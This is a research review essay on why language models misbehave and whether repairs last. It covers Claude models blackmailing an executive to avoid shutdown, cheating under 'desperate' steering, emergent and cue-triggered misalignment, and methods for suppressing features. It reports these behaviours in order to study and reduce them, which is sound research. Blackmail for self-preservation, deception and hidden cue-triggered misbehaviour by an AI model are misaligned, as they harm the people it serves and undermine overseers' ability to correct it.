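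The ethical advice helped more than the test-like scenarios, which doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the training account. If the model had lacked practice at acting with tools, the scenarios should have helped most, because they supplied that practice, and the advice should have helped little, because it is ordinary chat. Training on the topic of ethical advice was also not enough by itself. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to follow the constitution more closely, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%. It is more accurate to say that the safety training had not taught principles well enough for the model to apply them outside chat than to say that it included hardly any tools.

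Steering with the "calm" vector also reduced blackmail, but only in the runs where researchers applied it. Anthropic also suggests monitoring the emotion vectors for spikes of desperation as an early warning, and adding examples of resilience under pressure to the pretraining data. Kutasov and colleagues tried something similar to the second idea, writing about 12,000 stories whose characters set boundaries, manage self-criticism and stay composed in difficult conversations. Adding these to the earlier documents reduced misbehavior on the tests by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The team isn't sure the psychological content mattered, since any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked as well.

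### Do the accounts compete?

The two accounts mostly explain different things. The early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in some runs and not in others. The "desperate" vector helps explain that difference, but a gap in training cannot, because the weights were the same in every run. The gap explains why Sonnet 4 misbehaves more than a copy that was also trained on ethical advice. In Dretske's terms, the threat in the emails is the triggering cause, and training is the structuring cause that made the threat lead to blackmail.

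The accounts can be joined into one plausible chain, but the two studies didn't test it as a whole. In this chain, pretraining taught the model what desperate characters do, safety training failed to change this for agentic work, and a threat of shutdown then activated the "desperate" vector, which led to blackmail. The advice data could have worked in at least two ways. It might have made the vector less active when the model reads about its replacement, or it might have left the vector as active as before but stopped it from leading to blackmail. Measuring the vector's activity in the same model before and after the training would test the first possibility, and steering the model with the vector before and after would test the second.

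In one transcript of the blackmail scenario, a model trained on the advice set still listed blackmail among its options, then rejected it as coercive and accepted the shutdown. The training seems more likely to have changed how the model responded to the threat than to have stopped it from noticing the threat. However, under "desperate" steering, a model cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm, which is a reason not to infer much about internal features from what a model writes.

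The studies also used different models, with the steering experiments run on an early version of Sonnet 4.5 and the training experiments mainly on Sonnet 4 and smaller Haiku models. Both studies report a starting rate of 22%, but this is a coincidence, because one figure covers only blackmail scenarios and the other averages three kinds of misbehavior. Even a single model's rate depends heavily on the scenario, as with Sonnet 4's 79% and 25% in the 2025 tests. The vector that promotes blackmail in Sonnet 4.5 may have a weaker counterpart in Sonnet 4, or one that works alongside other features.

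### How can something missing be a cause?

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail partly to training that did not take place. Philosophers call such causes *omissions*. Bernstein's *The Metaphysics of Omissions* gives the example of a gardener who fails to water a plant, which then dies. Most people would say the gardener's failure caused the death, but it is puzzling how an event that never happened could cause anything.

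In *The Absent Relata Problem*, Botterill and Lavelle recommend starting with contrastive explanations, which explain why one thing happened rather than another, and separately investigating the processes that produced the effect. The plant died because its cells ran out of water, while the gardener's failure to water it explains why it died rather than lived. Likewise, everything that produced a blackmail message was present in the model, including its weights and whatever features were active. The missing training explains why Sonnet 4 wrote the message when a model with better safety training would not have.

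Another difficulty is that there are too many omissions. The neighbors and everyone else also failed to water the plant. Baltimore (2011) notes that people ordinarily treat only the gardener's failure as a cause and everyone else's as a background condition. This is presumably because watering the plant was the gardener's job. Novelists might have made Claude better behaved by writing more stories about trustworthy machines, but training Claude wasn't their job. The critical essay *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* (2026) similarly argues that even if stories about evil AI did cause the blackmail, the company that chose to train on them would be to blame, not the writers.

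Expectations about whose job it was cannot determine which of Anthropic's omissions mattered. Experimental models behaved better when Kutasov and colleagues added ethical advice, when they added positive stories, and when they added tools to safety exercises that had almost all lacked them. By Woodward's test, the lack of each is a cause, because supplying it changes the outcome. But the lack of any remedy that works would count as a cause by this test, whatever had originally gone wrong.

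### Does a successful remedy prove the diagnosis?

Sometimes a remedy only seems to work. The medical review *Why do ineffective treatments seem helpful?* describes how doctors and patients credit a treatment for a recovery that was due to the natural course of the disease or to a placebo effect. Kutasov and colleagues guard against this by comparing each model with one that had not trained on the extra data. Inferring the origin of a problem from a remedy that does work is harder, because the remedy may not act on the cause, as when a dehumidifier dries out a cellar that is wet because of a leaking pipe.

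Anthropic took this step in public. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) reports the company's view that the behavior came mainly from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". *Hyperstition*, in the critical essay's title, is the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps bring it about. In the discussion below the essay, its author offers two other explanations that fit the same results. The model may have learned from stories in which humans blackmail humans, and taken the role of the disgruntled employee in a plot obviously building to blackmail. Or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak tendency to seek power. In either case, training on a great many positive stories could have overwhelmed the real cause.

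One reader replied that the essay confused the question of why Claude blackmails people with the question of how to stop it. Stories about bad AI could be the cause even if ethical advice is the better remedy. The reader also argued that the positive stories are evidence about the cause, because they show that the kind of material found in pretraining still affects behavior after later training. That is right, but it is stronger evidence for the broad claim, that pretraining matters, than for the narrow claim about evil AI.

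Other evidence helps a little in choosing between these explanations. A general tendency to seek power should not depend much on what the AI is called, so the experiment with names counts somewhat against that explanation. It doesn't separate stories about evil AI from stories about human blackmailers. Neither does the "desperate" vector, which responded to the executive's desperation as well as the model's own. And one result from 2025 is awkward for any explanation in which the model is merely playing out a drama. When researchers asked Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in an evaluation. (Recognizing a safety test is not quite the same as recognizing a story, however, and the model's statements may not reflect what drove its behavior.)

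In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the suspected cause by removing it. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI, and then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. The scenarios fell into two groups, and the documents added to the training data described AI systems in situations like those in the first group only.

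| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, first group | Misaligned choices, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI contributes to misaligned choices, since removing it lowered the rate by 14 points in the first group. Adding positive documents lowered the rate by 36 points, even though all the negative text remained. Using that 36-point drop to estimate the effect of text about AI would therefore make it look more than twice as large as it was. Not all of the 14 points are due to stories about evil AI, because the filter also removed neutral discussion of AI.

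Negative text also didn't consistently increase misalignment. Extra documents about misaligned AI made no difference on the second group of questions. After all the models received the same later training, the one trained on those documents made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to target in later training. Their models are small and answered multiple-choice questions, so the results may not carry over to an agent with an email account. The corresponding experiment for Claude would be to pretrain a model without stories about evil AI, give it Claude 4's safety training, and run the blackmail test.

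## What remains in a finished model after the behavior has been suppressed?

Training on ethical advice reduced Sonnet 4's misalignment rate to about 1% in Anthropic's three scenarios. A model with such a low rate may still misbehave on prompts unlike those in the test, or relearn the behavior with further training. It may also still represent whatever the behavior depended on, without acting on it. Researchers have looked for all three possibilities, mostly in models they had first trained to misbehave, and have usually found something. How much they find depends on the suppression method, and some apparent remnants would also appear in a model that never had the behavior.

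### Misbehavior that needs a cue

Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code from the original experiment with ordinary helpful conversations and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixtures. They asked the models eight standard questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck. They asked each question plainly and again with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string.

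| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, code format | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, code format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

GPT-4o showed hardly any misalignment on the plain questions when good conversations made up just a tenth of the mixture. But the code format still brought out almost as much misalignment as before, even when good conversations made up four fifths. The misaligned answers were as broad as in the original experiment, with harmful advice and extreme opinions on subjects unrelated to code. Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment* because it appears only when a prompt resembles the training context.

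The resemblance can be in subject as well as format. In another dataset, a fifth of the recipes contained poison, and all the poisoned recipes were for fish. GPT-4o trained on these recipes gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to a matching question that didn't mention fishing.

*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) suggests why good data can fail to remove the misbehavior. If the bad examples are all about computer security and the good ones are about everything else, the model can reduce its training error by linking bad answers to any mention of security. More good conversations about other topics will not break this link, because they never pair security with a good answer.

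They tested the idea on Qwen 2.5 7B, which they fine-tuned on 5,400 examples of bad security, legal or medical advice, plus a fifth as many good examples. In some versions, half of the good examples were copies of the other half, changed only by adding a sentence about somebody's situation to the user's message. They then put a sentence about a situation in the relevant field before each test question.

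| Good examples added | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ones only | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half with a sentence from everyday chats | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half with a sentence from the bad examples' prompts | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Copies without an added sentence did not help, so the added sentence caused the improvement. But sentences from everyday chats, unrelated to security, law or medicine, still produced about three quarters of the improvement. The model had apparently linked bad answers to users who describe a situation before asking something, and only partly to the topic. These results come from one small model, which still gave bad advice more than 92% of the time when users asked for advice in the field it had trained on, because the method is meant to leave the narrow task unchanged.

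### Ten answers in 2,400

A developer who finds a fault in a trained model can't change the data it was trained on, so Dubiński and colleagues also fine-tuned models on insecure code first and good conversations afterwards. After 10,000 good conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time in the code format, about ten times its rate on plain questions.

This could count as a success, because the same system prompt had produced a rate more than 50 times higher in the model trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code. The counts are also tiny. Three models each gave 100 answers to each of eight questions, so 0.41% is about ten answers in 2,400, and the rate on plain questions corresponds to about one. The tenfold difference means little because the lower rate rests on about one answer.

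It could also count as an incomplete repair. The misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions, at a rate of around 1.6% on those two, whereas the original GPT-4o gave none in the code format. Dubiński and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and again when they took the good conversations from a different source, so it is unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

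Both readings seem right, but they matter to different people. A company that wants to know how much misbehavior its users will meet can take some comfort from 0.41%, unless it sells a coding assistant, whose users send prompts like this all day. Someone who wants to know whether the later training removed the tendency has to conclude that it did not quite do so. (The remainder can be much larger. The paper cites a study of models that had learned to cheat in reinforcement learning, where up to 70% of the misalignment survived safety training on some agentic tests.)

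### When the training instruction becomes the cue

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that makes the bad examples look requested, and removes it afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in every example. This largely prevented misalignment when they tested the models without a system prompt. But the models still gave misaligned answers under innocent prompts, such as one that told the model to be "maximally truth-seeking". The same prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

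A second experiment trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions whose answers fit Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive answer format, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. The researchers then inoculated models by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. Seven of ten inoculated models called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of replies, although inoculation failed completely in one. Giving the models the same instruction after training raised the rate to nearly 100%, compared with 31% without inoculation. Telling them never to adopt an unexpected character also made them call themselves Hitler in many replies.

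With a different inoculation instruction, only close paraphrases triggered the behavior. A developer therefore can't easily tell from a prompt's wording whether it will be a trigger, and a test that uses only the exact training instruction will miss some triggers.

The inoculation prompt became a weaker cue for misalignment when a model trained on its own answers or on answers that came with reasoning. After GPT-4.1 trained on deliberately false trivia answers written by another model, the prompt produced misaligned answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written the false answers itself. For DeepSeek-V3.1, training on another model's answers together with their reasoning reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. The reasoning itself may account for only part of this drop, since training on the same answers with the reasoning deleted gave a rate of 6.3%. In reinforcement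 learning, a model normally learns from its own answers, often with reasoning, so inoculation may leave less behind there than in these experiments, but Dubiński and colleagues did not test that directly.

### Training the behavior back in

A model can also pass every test, with and without cues, and then lose its good behavior the next time somebody fine-tunes it. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges a repair by three measures. *Suppression* is how much the misbehavior falls immediately, *durability* is how much it stays down under further training, and *capability* is how well the model still does its ordinary work.

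They first trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to cheat. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, most of which came with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a senior researcher at MIT had chosen it. In the training replies, the assistant noticed the hint and followed it. To measure cheating, they took the questions that the model got right without a hint and counted how often a hint made it switch to the wrong answer. The rate rose from 26.1% before fine-tuning to 70.3% after.

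They then tried to suppress the habit in several ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning used 1,000 new questions with misleading hints, each paired with sound reasoning and the right answer.
- Reinforcement learning had the model answer each question four times, rewarding the right answer and penalizing the hinted one.
- Their own method, PEARL, is reinforcement learning in which some answers start partway through. The model receives the opening of a reply that is already heading toward cheating, and earns a reward if it recovers.

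In ordinary reinforcement learning, once a model rarely starts to cheat, it gets almost no practice at stopping. PEARL is meant to solve this problem.

| Cheating rate in GPT-OSS-20B | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after suppression | 5.9% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| After 500 of the original cheating examples | 7.5% | 9.4% | 5.8% |
| After 2,000 of them | 35.5% | 36.3% | 21.8% |
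| After 6,000 unrelated math and coding examples | 11.1% | 12.4% | 4.1% |

The first two methods look nearly as good as PEARL right after suppression, but the gap widens with retraining. But on Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL after retraining on 2,000 cheating examples.

Gradient ascent, another method, shows why capability also has to be measured. It trains a model to make cheating replies less likely, while other examples are meant to preserve its normal answers. On Qwen3-4B it reduced cheating to 0.6%, the lowest rate of any method, but the model also got only 0.7% of the hinted questions right.

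He and colleagues repeated the exercise with a version of GPT-OSS-20B that they had fine-tuned on insecure code, which gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on general safety conversations reduced this to 3.8%, while a short round of the same fine-tuning followed by PEARL reduced it to 1.0%. They then trained both models on the insecure code again, with three passes through all 6,000 examples. The rate rose to 14.8% in the model that had only supervised fine-tuning and to 1.7% in the PEARL model. Unrelated math and coding examples did not revive the behavior.

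A repair can appear durable because of a trivial feature of the training data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen 2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round misaligned the model again.

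### "Back to normal" and "gone"

GPT-OSS-20B cheated 26.1% of the time before it was trained to cheat, so restoring its original behavior would still leave it cheating on about a quarter of the questions. The suppressed models cheated only 2% to 7% of the time, well below the original rate.

That still doesn't show that the planted habit was gone. A model that still contains something from the bad training can misbehave no more often than it would have without that training. A rate of 5.9% could mean that the fine-tuning erased the planted habit along with most of the model's original readiness to take hints. It could equally mean that both are still there, and that the model has learned something new that usually overrides them.

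The return of a behavior under retraining is not, by itself, evidence that any of it remained. A behavior that is still partly there should return faster than it formed, but testing this requires a comparison with a model that never had the behavior. He and colleagues report such a comparison only for the insecure code. The untouched GPT-OSS-20B rose from 1.5% to 13.3% after 2,000 examples of insecure code and to 26.5% after 18,000. The model repaired by fine-tuning reached 7.2% and 14.8%, so the insecure code affected it less than it affected a model that had never seen any.

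This comparison also doesn't prove that nothing was left. The repaired models had extra safety training, which could have slowed the behavior's return enough to hide a remnant. A fairer comparison would give the untouched model the same safety training first.

The math and coding examples are more revealing because they contained no cheating for the model to learn from. The cheating rate still rose from 5.9% to 11.1%, so something already in the model must have come back. It might have been the planted habit or the older readiness to take hints, since all the rates in that test stayed below the original 26.1%. To tell them apart, researchers could put a copy of the original model through the same suppression and math and coding training, and see whether its rate rises as much.

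*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) reports a cleaner experiment, on a capability rather than a bad habit. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they then trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, because some of its Korean was still in the weights. A new network that started from random weights and copied the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

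Two models trained differently can give the same replies and still have different weights. Further training starts from those weights, so a model's earlier training can affect its replies after fine-tuning even if it made no difference to them before.

The results for Korean and insecure code point in opposite directions, possibly because the two take such different amounts of training to learn. Learning a language takes a huge amount of text, so whatever remains of it gives a model a big head start on relearning it. Broad misalignment can appear after a few hundred bad examples, as Paulo and colleagues found with career advice, so any remnant of it can give only a much smaller head start.

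### How an output can vanish while its representation stays

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, looked at what suppression does inside a network small enough for them to trace every contribution. The network compresses 16 input features into four internal numbers and then rebuilds the 16:

h = Ex and x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b)

Here x is the input, h holds the four internal numbers and x̂ is the output. E and U are tables of weights, b holds one constant (a *bias*) for each output, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Sixteen features can't each have a separate direction in four dimensions, so some must share. In the main experiment, two features called A and B pointed in exactly opposite directions. The researchers trained the network to stop outputting B but keep outputting the rest, and held E fixed so the internal representation couldn't change.

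If B is the only feature present, with strength m, the input to ReLU is qm + b, where q measures how strongly B raises its own output. Suppose training has left q at 0.5 and pushed b down to −0.6 (invented values). As B's strength goes from 0.2 to 1, the input rises from −0.5 to −0.1. ReLU turns all of these values into zero, so B disappears from the output, although its strength can still be calculated exactly from the input. If b is raised to −0.05, the output runs from 0.05 to 0.45 over the same range, and B is visible again.

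Something similar happened in the trained networks. The researchers measured how often B's output was higher for an input that contained B than for one that did not, where 50% is chance. The figure was 50.5% after suppression and rose to 81.5% when they restored B's old bias, which is a single number. This recovery was real but partial. At a false alarm rate of about 1%, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

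They also tried replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which made B's output larger but recovered nothing. The output rose most for inputs that did not contain B, and the figure dropped to 15.9%. Any claim to have reactivated a suppressed feature needs a check like this, because a stronger output may be unrelated to the feature.

The signal survived in these networks partly because the researchers had frozen the representation. When they let E change as well, B's contribution shrank to about 1% of its former size, and restoring the bias no longer helped. Whether B still seemed to be present depended on the test. A simple linear test for B on the four internal numbers did barely better than chance. A more flexible test still ranked inputs correctly about 72% of the time, although a little added noise wiped that out too.

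Samanta and colleagues say that their study does not establish that language models behave this way, but studies of larger systems have related findings. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) argues that tests of a model's outputs can't show whether features are gone or merely inactive. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that small changes near a language model's output can distort its test scores while the underlying features stay intact. Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature was also sometimes unusually active in models that gave few or no misaligned answers. This could be because a feature affects answers only once it passes a threshold, but other explanations are possible.

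### Editing the feature instead

All the findings in this section about cues and retraining in language models come from ordinary training against a behavior, where researchers chose the data and rewards but not what changed inside the model. When researchers edit a feature instead, they know exactly what they changed inside the model and have to find out how it affects the behavior.

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, made such edits permanent by building the ablation into the weights:

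W′ = W − ddᵀW

Here W is a table of weights whose output is added to the model's running list of numbers, and d is the direction for refusal. After the edit, these weights can no longer add anything along d. The researchers made this edit to three Llama models and applied a weaker, adjustable version to two others. Refusing harmful requests is usually desirable, but removing refusal is a convenient way to test whether an edit lasts.

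On average, the edit cut refusals of harmful requests from 90% to 6%. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on a general-purpose dataset in which about one example in a thousand was a refusal. Refusals rose back to 61%, and the edit lost 69% of its effect. Yet across all their runs, further training reversed on average only 0.4% of the edits' change to the weights along the steering direction, so the refusals evidently returned through a different mechanism. After reinforcement learning on different data, the refusal rate was 7%, but because the data also differed, this doesn't show that reinforcement learning undoes such edits less than fine-tuning does.

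In the small network, B could return because its representation was still there, but in these models the behavior returned even though the edit was still in place. A developer who finds the edit intact in the weights therefore can't conclude that the repair still works, and a low misalignment rate doesn't show that the tendency is gone. In both cases, the developer has to test the behavior again after any further training.

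Measurements from one kind of repair don't apply to the other, and the two have different side effects. In the small network, removing B's direction more than doubled the error on A, because A and B shared that direction, whereas training only B's output to stay off left A unharmed. Editing a feature in a language model carries a similar risk wherever features overlap. Training against a behavior makes less precise changes, but it can act on several routes to the behavior at once. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) compares the two kinds of repair on the same misaligned agent, which handles both images and text. Fine-tuning on good examples reduced misalignment more than subtracting a steering vector did, but neither eliminated it.

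It is less clear whether a cue can bring back a behavior that researchers suppressed by editing a feature. Dubiński and colleagues did not test steering, and Glass and colleagues measured refusals on a single set of 100 harmful requests. In testing PEARL, He and colleagues did not use code-format prompts either, so even its 1.7% figure could leave out some conditional misalignment.

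## Is it better to block the feature during training or to change what the training teaches?

Developers who suspect that some of their training material is bad can block a feature that mediates the unwanted behavior while the model trains, or they can change what the training teaches by removing or rewording examples or correcting the reward. Blocking a feature can work very well in a short fine-tuning run. But training on the same data still favors any other way of producing the behavior, and in one experiment the misbehavior returned that way. Changing what the training teaches can stop it from favoring the behavior, provided developers know what is wrong with the material. Neither approach has consistently done better in direct comparisons.

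### A penalty on twenty features

In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice. After one pass through the data, the model gave misaligned answers to about 40% of a separate set of test questions. They used steering to pick 20 features at layer 20 that could both induce and reduce this misalignment. Then they fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty on those features.

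At each training step, their method runs the model in training and a frozen copy of the original on the same example. Let z be a feature's level in the model in training and b its level in the frozen copy. Some of the 20 features had risen during the bad training (call this set K⁺) and the others had fallen (K⁻). The penalty, averaged over the tokens of the reply, is

L(block) = Σ over K⁺ of ReLU(z − b)² + Σ over K⁻ of ReLU(b − z)²

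and the model trains on the total loss

L(total) = L(fine-tuning) + λ L(block).

The ReLU makes the penalty one-sided. If a feature in K⁺ is at 0.2 in the frozen copy and 0.5 in the new model, it adds 0.3², or 0.09, to the penalty. If it is at 0.1 in the new model, it adds nothing. λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the ordinary goal of fitting the data.

With λ at 1,000, misalignment fell from 40% to 21%. With λ at 100,000 it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then reused the same 20 features while training on six kinds of bad data, including bad legal advice and vulnerable code. At λ = 13,000, misalignment was 93% lower on average than without the penalty. Incoherence was 2.7 percentage points higher, and performance on the trained task was 4.1% lower in relative terms.

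The "trained task" here is giving bad advice in one field. Few developers would want to preserve that, but it is a demanding test because the method has to let the model learn the behavior while preventing it from spreading beyond that field.

The choice of features mattered a lot. Penalizing 20 random features did not reduce misalignment, and penalizing the 20 whose activity had changed most reduced it only partly. The penalty also worked less well when the researchers shuffled which features it kept from rising and which it kept from falling.

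### How the misalignment came back

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept training on the same data, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. In the model they examined most closely, trained for two passes with λ at 3,000, it reached about 32%. The penalty had stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 blocked features had not become active again. They considered three explanations:

- The features' meanings had drifted during training, so that the penalty no longer applied to the right thing.
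- Layer 20 contained other features that could do the same job, and the penalty did not cover them.
- The later layers, 21 to 32, had learned to produce misaligned answers from a layer 20 that looked normal.

To test the explanation based on later layers, they froze those layers and trained only the rest, but misalignment still returned. They also used *activation patching*, which copies activations from one model into another during a run. Each time the misaligned model generated a token, they replaced its layer-20 activation with the original model's activation on the same text. Misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers, even though the later layers still had their new weights, so the signal for misalignment must have been present by layer 20.

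This makes the third explanation unlikely but does not distinguish between the first two. Patching replaces the whole activation, so it would work whether the old features had changed meaning or new ones had taken over. The evidence against drift is weaker. Earlier studies found that features usually survive fine-tuning, and the autoencoder still reconstructed layer 20 accurately after the extra training, though it might do so even if some features had changed meaning.

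Ustaomeroglu and Qu favor the second explanation and have some direct evidence for it. When they repeated their search on the model whose misalignment had returned, they found new features at layer 20 that could steer it, with about 60% of the original set's average effect. Blocking all 100 old and new features together kept misalignment lower during long training.

A small calculation shows why a bigger penalty is no cure. Suppose a model can supply a bad trait through the blocked feature, by an amount w, or through some other feature, by an amount u, and that the data fit best when the two add up to 1. Training then minimizes

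(1 − w − u)² + λw².

If the blocked feature were the only route, the best value of w would be 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.1 when λ is 9. With both routes open, setting w = 0 and u = 1 makes the expression zero for any λ. The trait is then fully present with no penalty, much as in the real model. If the second route is slow to learn, a short run may end before it has much effect, which would fit the good results after one pass.

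It is less obvious why the new route also leads to broad misalignment. The training data contained only financial questions, so a model that gave bad financial advice but otherwise behaved well would also have fit the data. Drake and Eberstadt cite work by Anna Soligo and colleagues that treats broad misalignment as the solution with the lower loss. If that is right, training pushes the model toward a generally bad character again whenever there is a route to one.

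### Supplying the trait during training

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Each is a difference between average activations. The same team tried penalizing a trait's direction during fine-tuning, but according to Nadaf this failed because fine-tuning produced the trait through other directions.

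Their alternative, preventative steering, *adds* the bad trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Drake and Eberstadt describe this as canceling the pressure to learn the trait. If the vector already makes the model sycophantic, fine-tuning puts little pressure on the weights to encode sycophancy.

The same reasoning predicts what other interventions along the direction should do. Suppose the data fit best when the trait has a strength of 5, and that the model can supply it only along this direction. (The numbers are invented, and real models are not this tidy.)

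| What researchers do during training | What the weights learn | Trait once they stop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Add 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Ablate the direction | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the vector makes things worse because the weights have to compensate for the subtraction. With ablation, whatever the weights supply along the direction has no effect on the output, so strengthening it does not reduce the training loss.

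Drake and Eberstadt found that subtraction can do harm in real models. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on bad medical advice while steering it away from the misaligned persona. Steering raised the misalignment rate from 24.2% to 49.7% in this model and from 19.2% to 28.4% in the 32B model. The increase appeared in all three training runs at each size, and random vectors of the same length did not raise the rate. A vector that reduces misbehavior in a finished model could therefore produce a worse model if a developer applies it during training.

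*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues published in 2025, is in the last row of the table. It removes the directions for an unwanted concept from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning, and the finished model then runs normally. Drake and Eberstadt report that it reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. In their own version, they ablated a single persona direction during LoRA training on insecure code, which left 0.8% to 2.0% of coherent prose answers misaligned, compared with 5.1% to 10.0% for a random direction. In the run for which they report both misalignment and insecure code, the model still wrote insecure code almost as often.

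Nadaf suppressed misalignment more completely, but his model also failed to learn the bad advice it was trained on. He trained Qwen 2.5 14B while keeping a small set of persona directions out of its activations, and misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Unlike in BLOCK-EM, the misalignment did not return on a second pass. The model's score on the bad-advice task, however, dropped from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf could not tell whether he had removed a misaligned persona or the ability to play any bad character. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, point out that anything that stops a model from learning will prevent emergent misalignment, including a learning rate of zero.

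Where researchers block the directions also matters. When Nadaf instead kept the weight updates from moving along them, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without any filter. Weight changes in other directions could evidently still produce the persona in the activations.

### Ablating four features before or after

A small study shows that the timing of an ablation can matter a lot. In *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), Enkhbayar fine-tuned small models on code with security holes and identified four features that were unusually active when the models reproduced such code. Holding those features at zero while the finished model wrote its answers had no useful effect, and 88% of the answers still contained vulnerable code. When he held them at zero during fine-tuning instead, the rate was 0%, with what he describes as a modest loss of general coding ability.

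His explanation is that a finished model has several routes to the vulnerable code, so closing a few leaves others open. Nadaf's results show the same pattern. Removing his directions from an already misaligned model eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

Enkhbayar tested only models with at most 3 billion parameters, and he does not report what happens when four random features are held at zero during training. He also does not report results from longer training, which undid the penalty in BLOCK-EM. If redundant routes explain the failure at inference, further training on the same code might well strengthen one of them.

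### Steering against one trait and changing another

Blocking or adding a direction can also affect behavior that nobody meant to change. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, note that earlier support for preventative steering rested on tests of general knowledge, which the steering hardly affects. To measure refusals as well, they fine-tuned three models on data that encourages hallucination (made-up facts) while adding the hallucination vector at various strengths. They then removed the vector and counted how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test.

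| Model | Harmful requests met, no steering | Harmful requests met, strongest steering | Hallucination score, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Without steering, the fine-tuned models scored between 89% and 100% on the traits they had trained on. Steering them with the "hallucination" vector therefore left most of the hallucination in place while greatly reducing compliance with harmful requests.

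The side effect was mostly welcome here, but it may depend on the data. Training on the hallucination set had made the models much less likely to refuse harmful requests. Llama complied with 61% of them after that training, but only 8% after training on sycophantic examples. The steering may mainly have prevented this damage. With the sycophancy vector, the changes were smaller and went in different directions on different tests. In Llama, compliance on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance on another set of unsafe requests fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so these small differences could be noise. The large drops for hallucination are much less likely to be noise because they appeared in all three models.

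### Asking for the bad behavior

Inoculation prompting changes the prompts in the training data rather than the model's activations. Developers replace each prompt with one that asks for whatever is wrong with the reply, and leave the reply unchanged. The idea is that a model learns little about how to behave by default from a reply that follows an instruction.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried it on four kinds of flawed data. In one set, every solution to a programming problem cheated by writing in the answer to the one visible test. They added an instruction to write code that works only on that test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before, apparently because it had learned useful things from the data, such as how to format an answer. Unrelated instructions, such as avoiding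 a particular programming language, worked much worse, so the benefit did not come merely from changing the prompt between training and testing.

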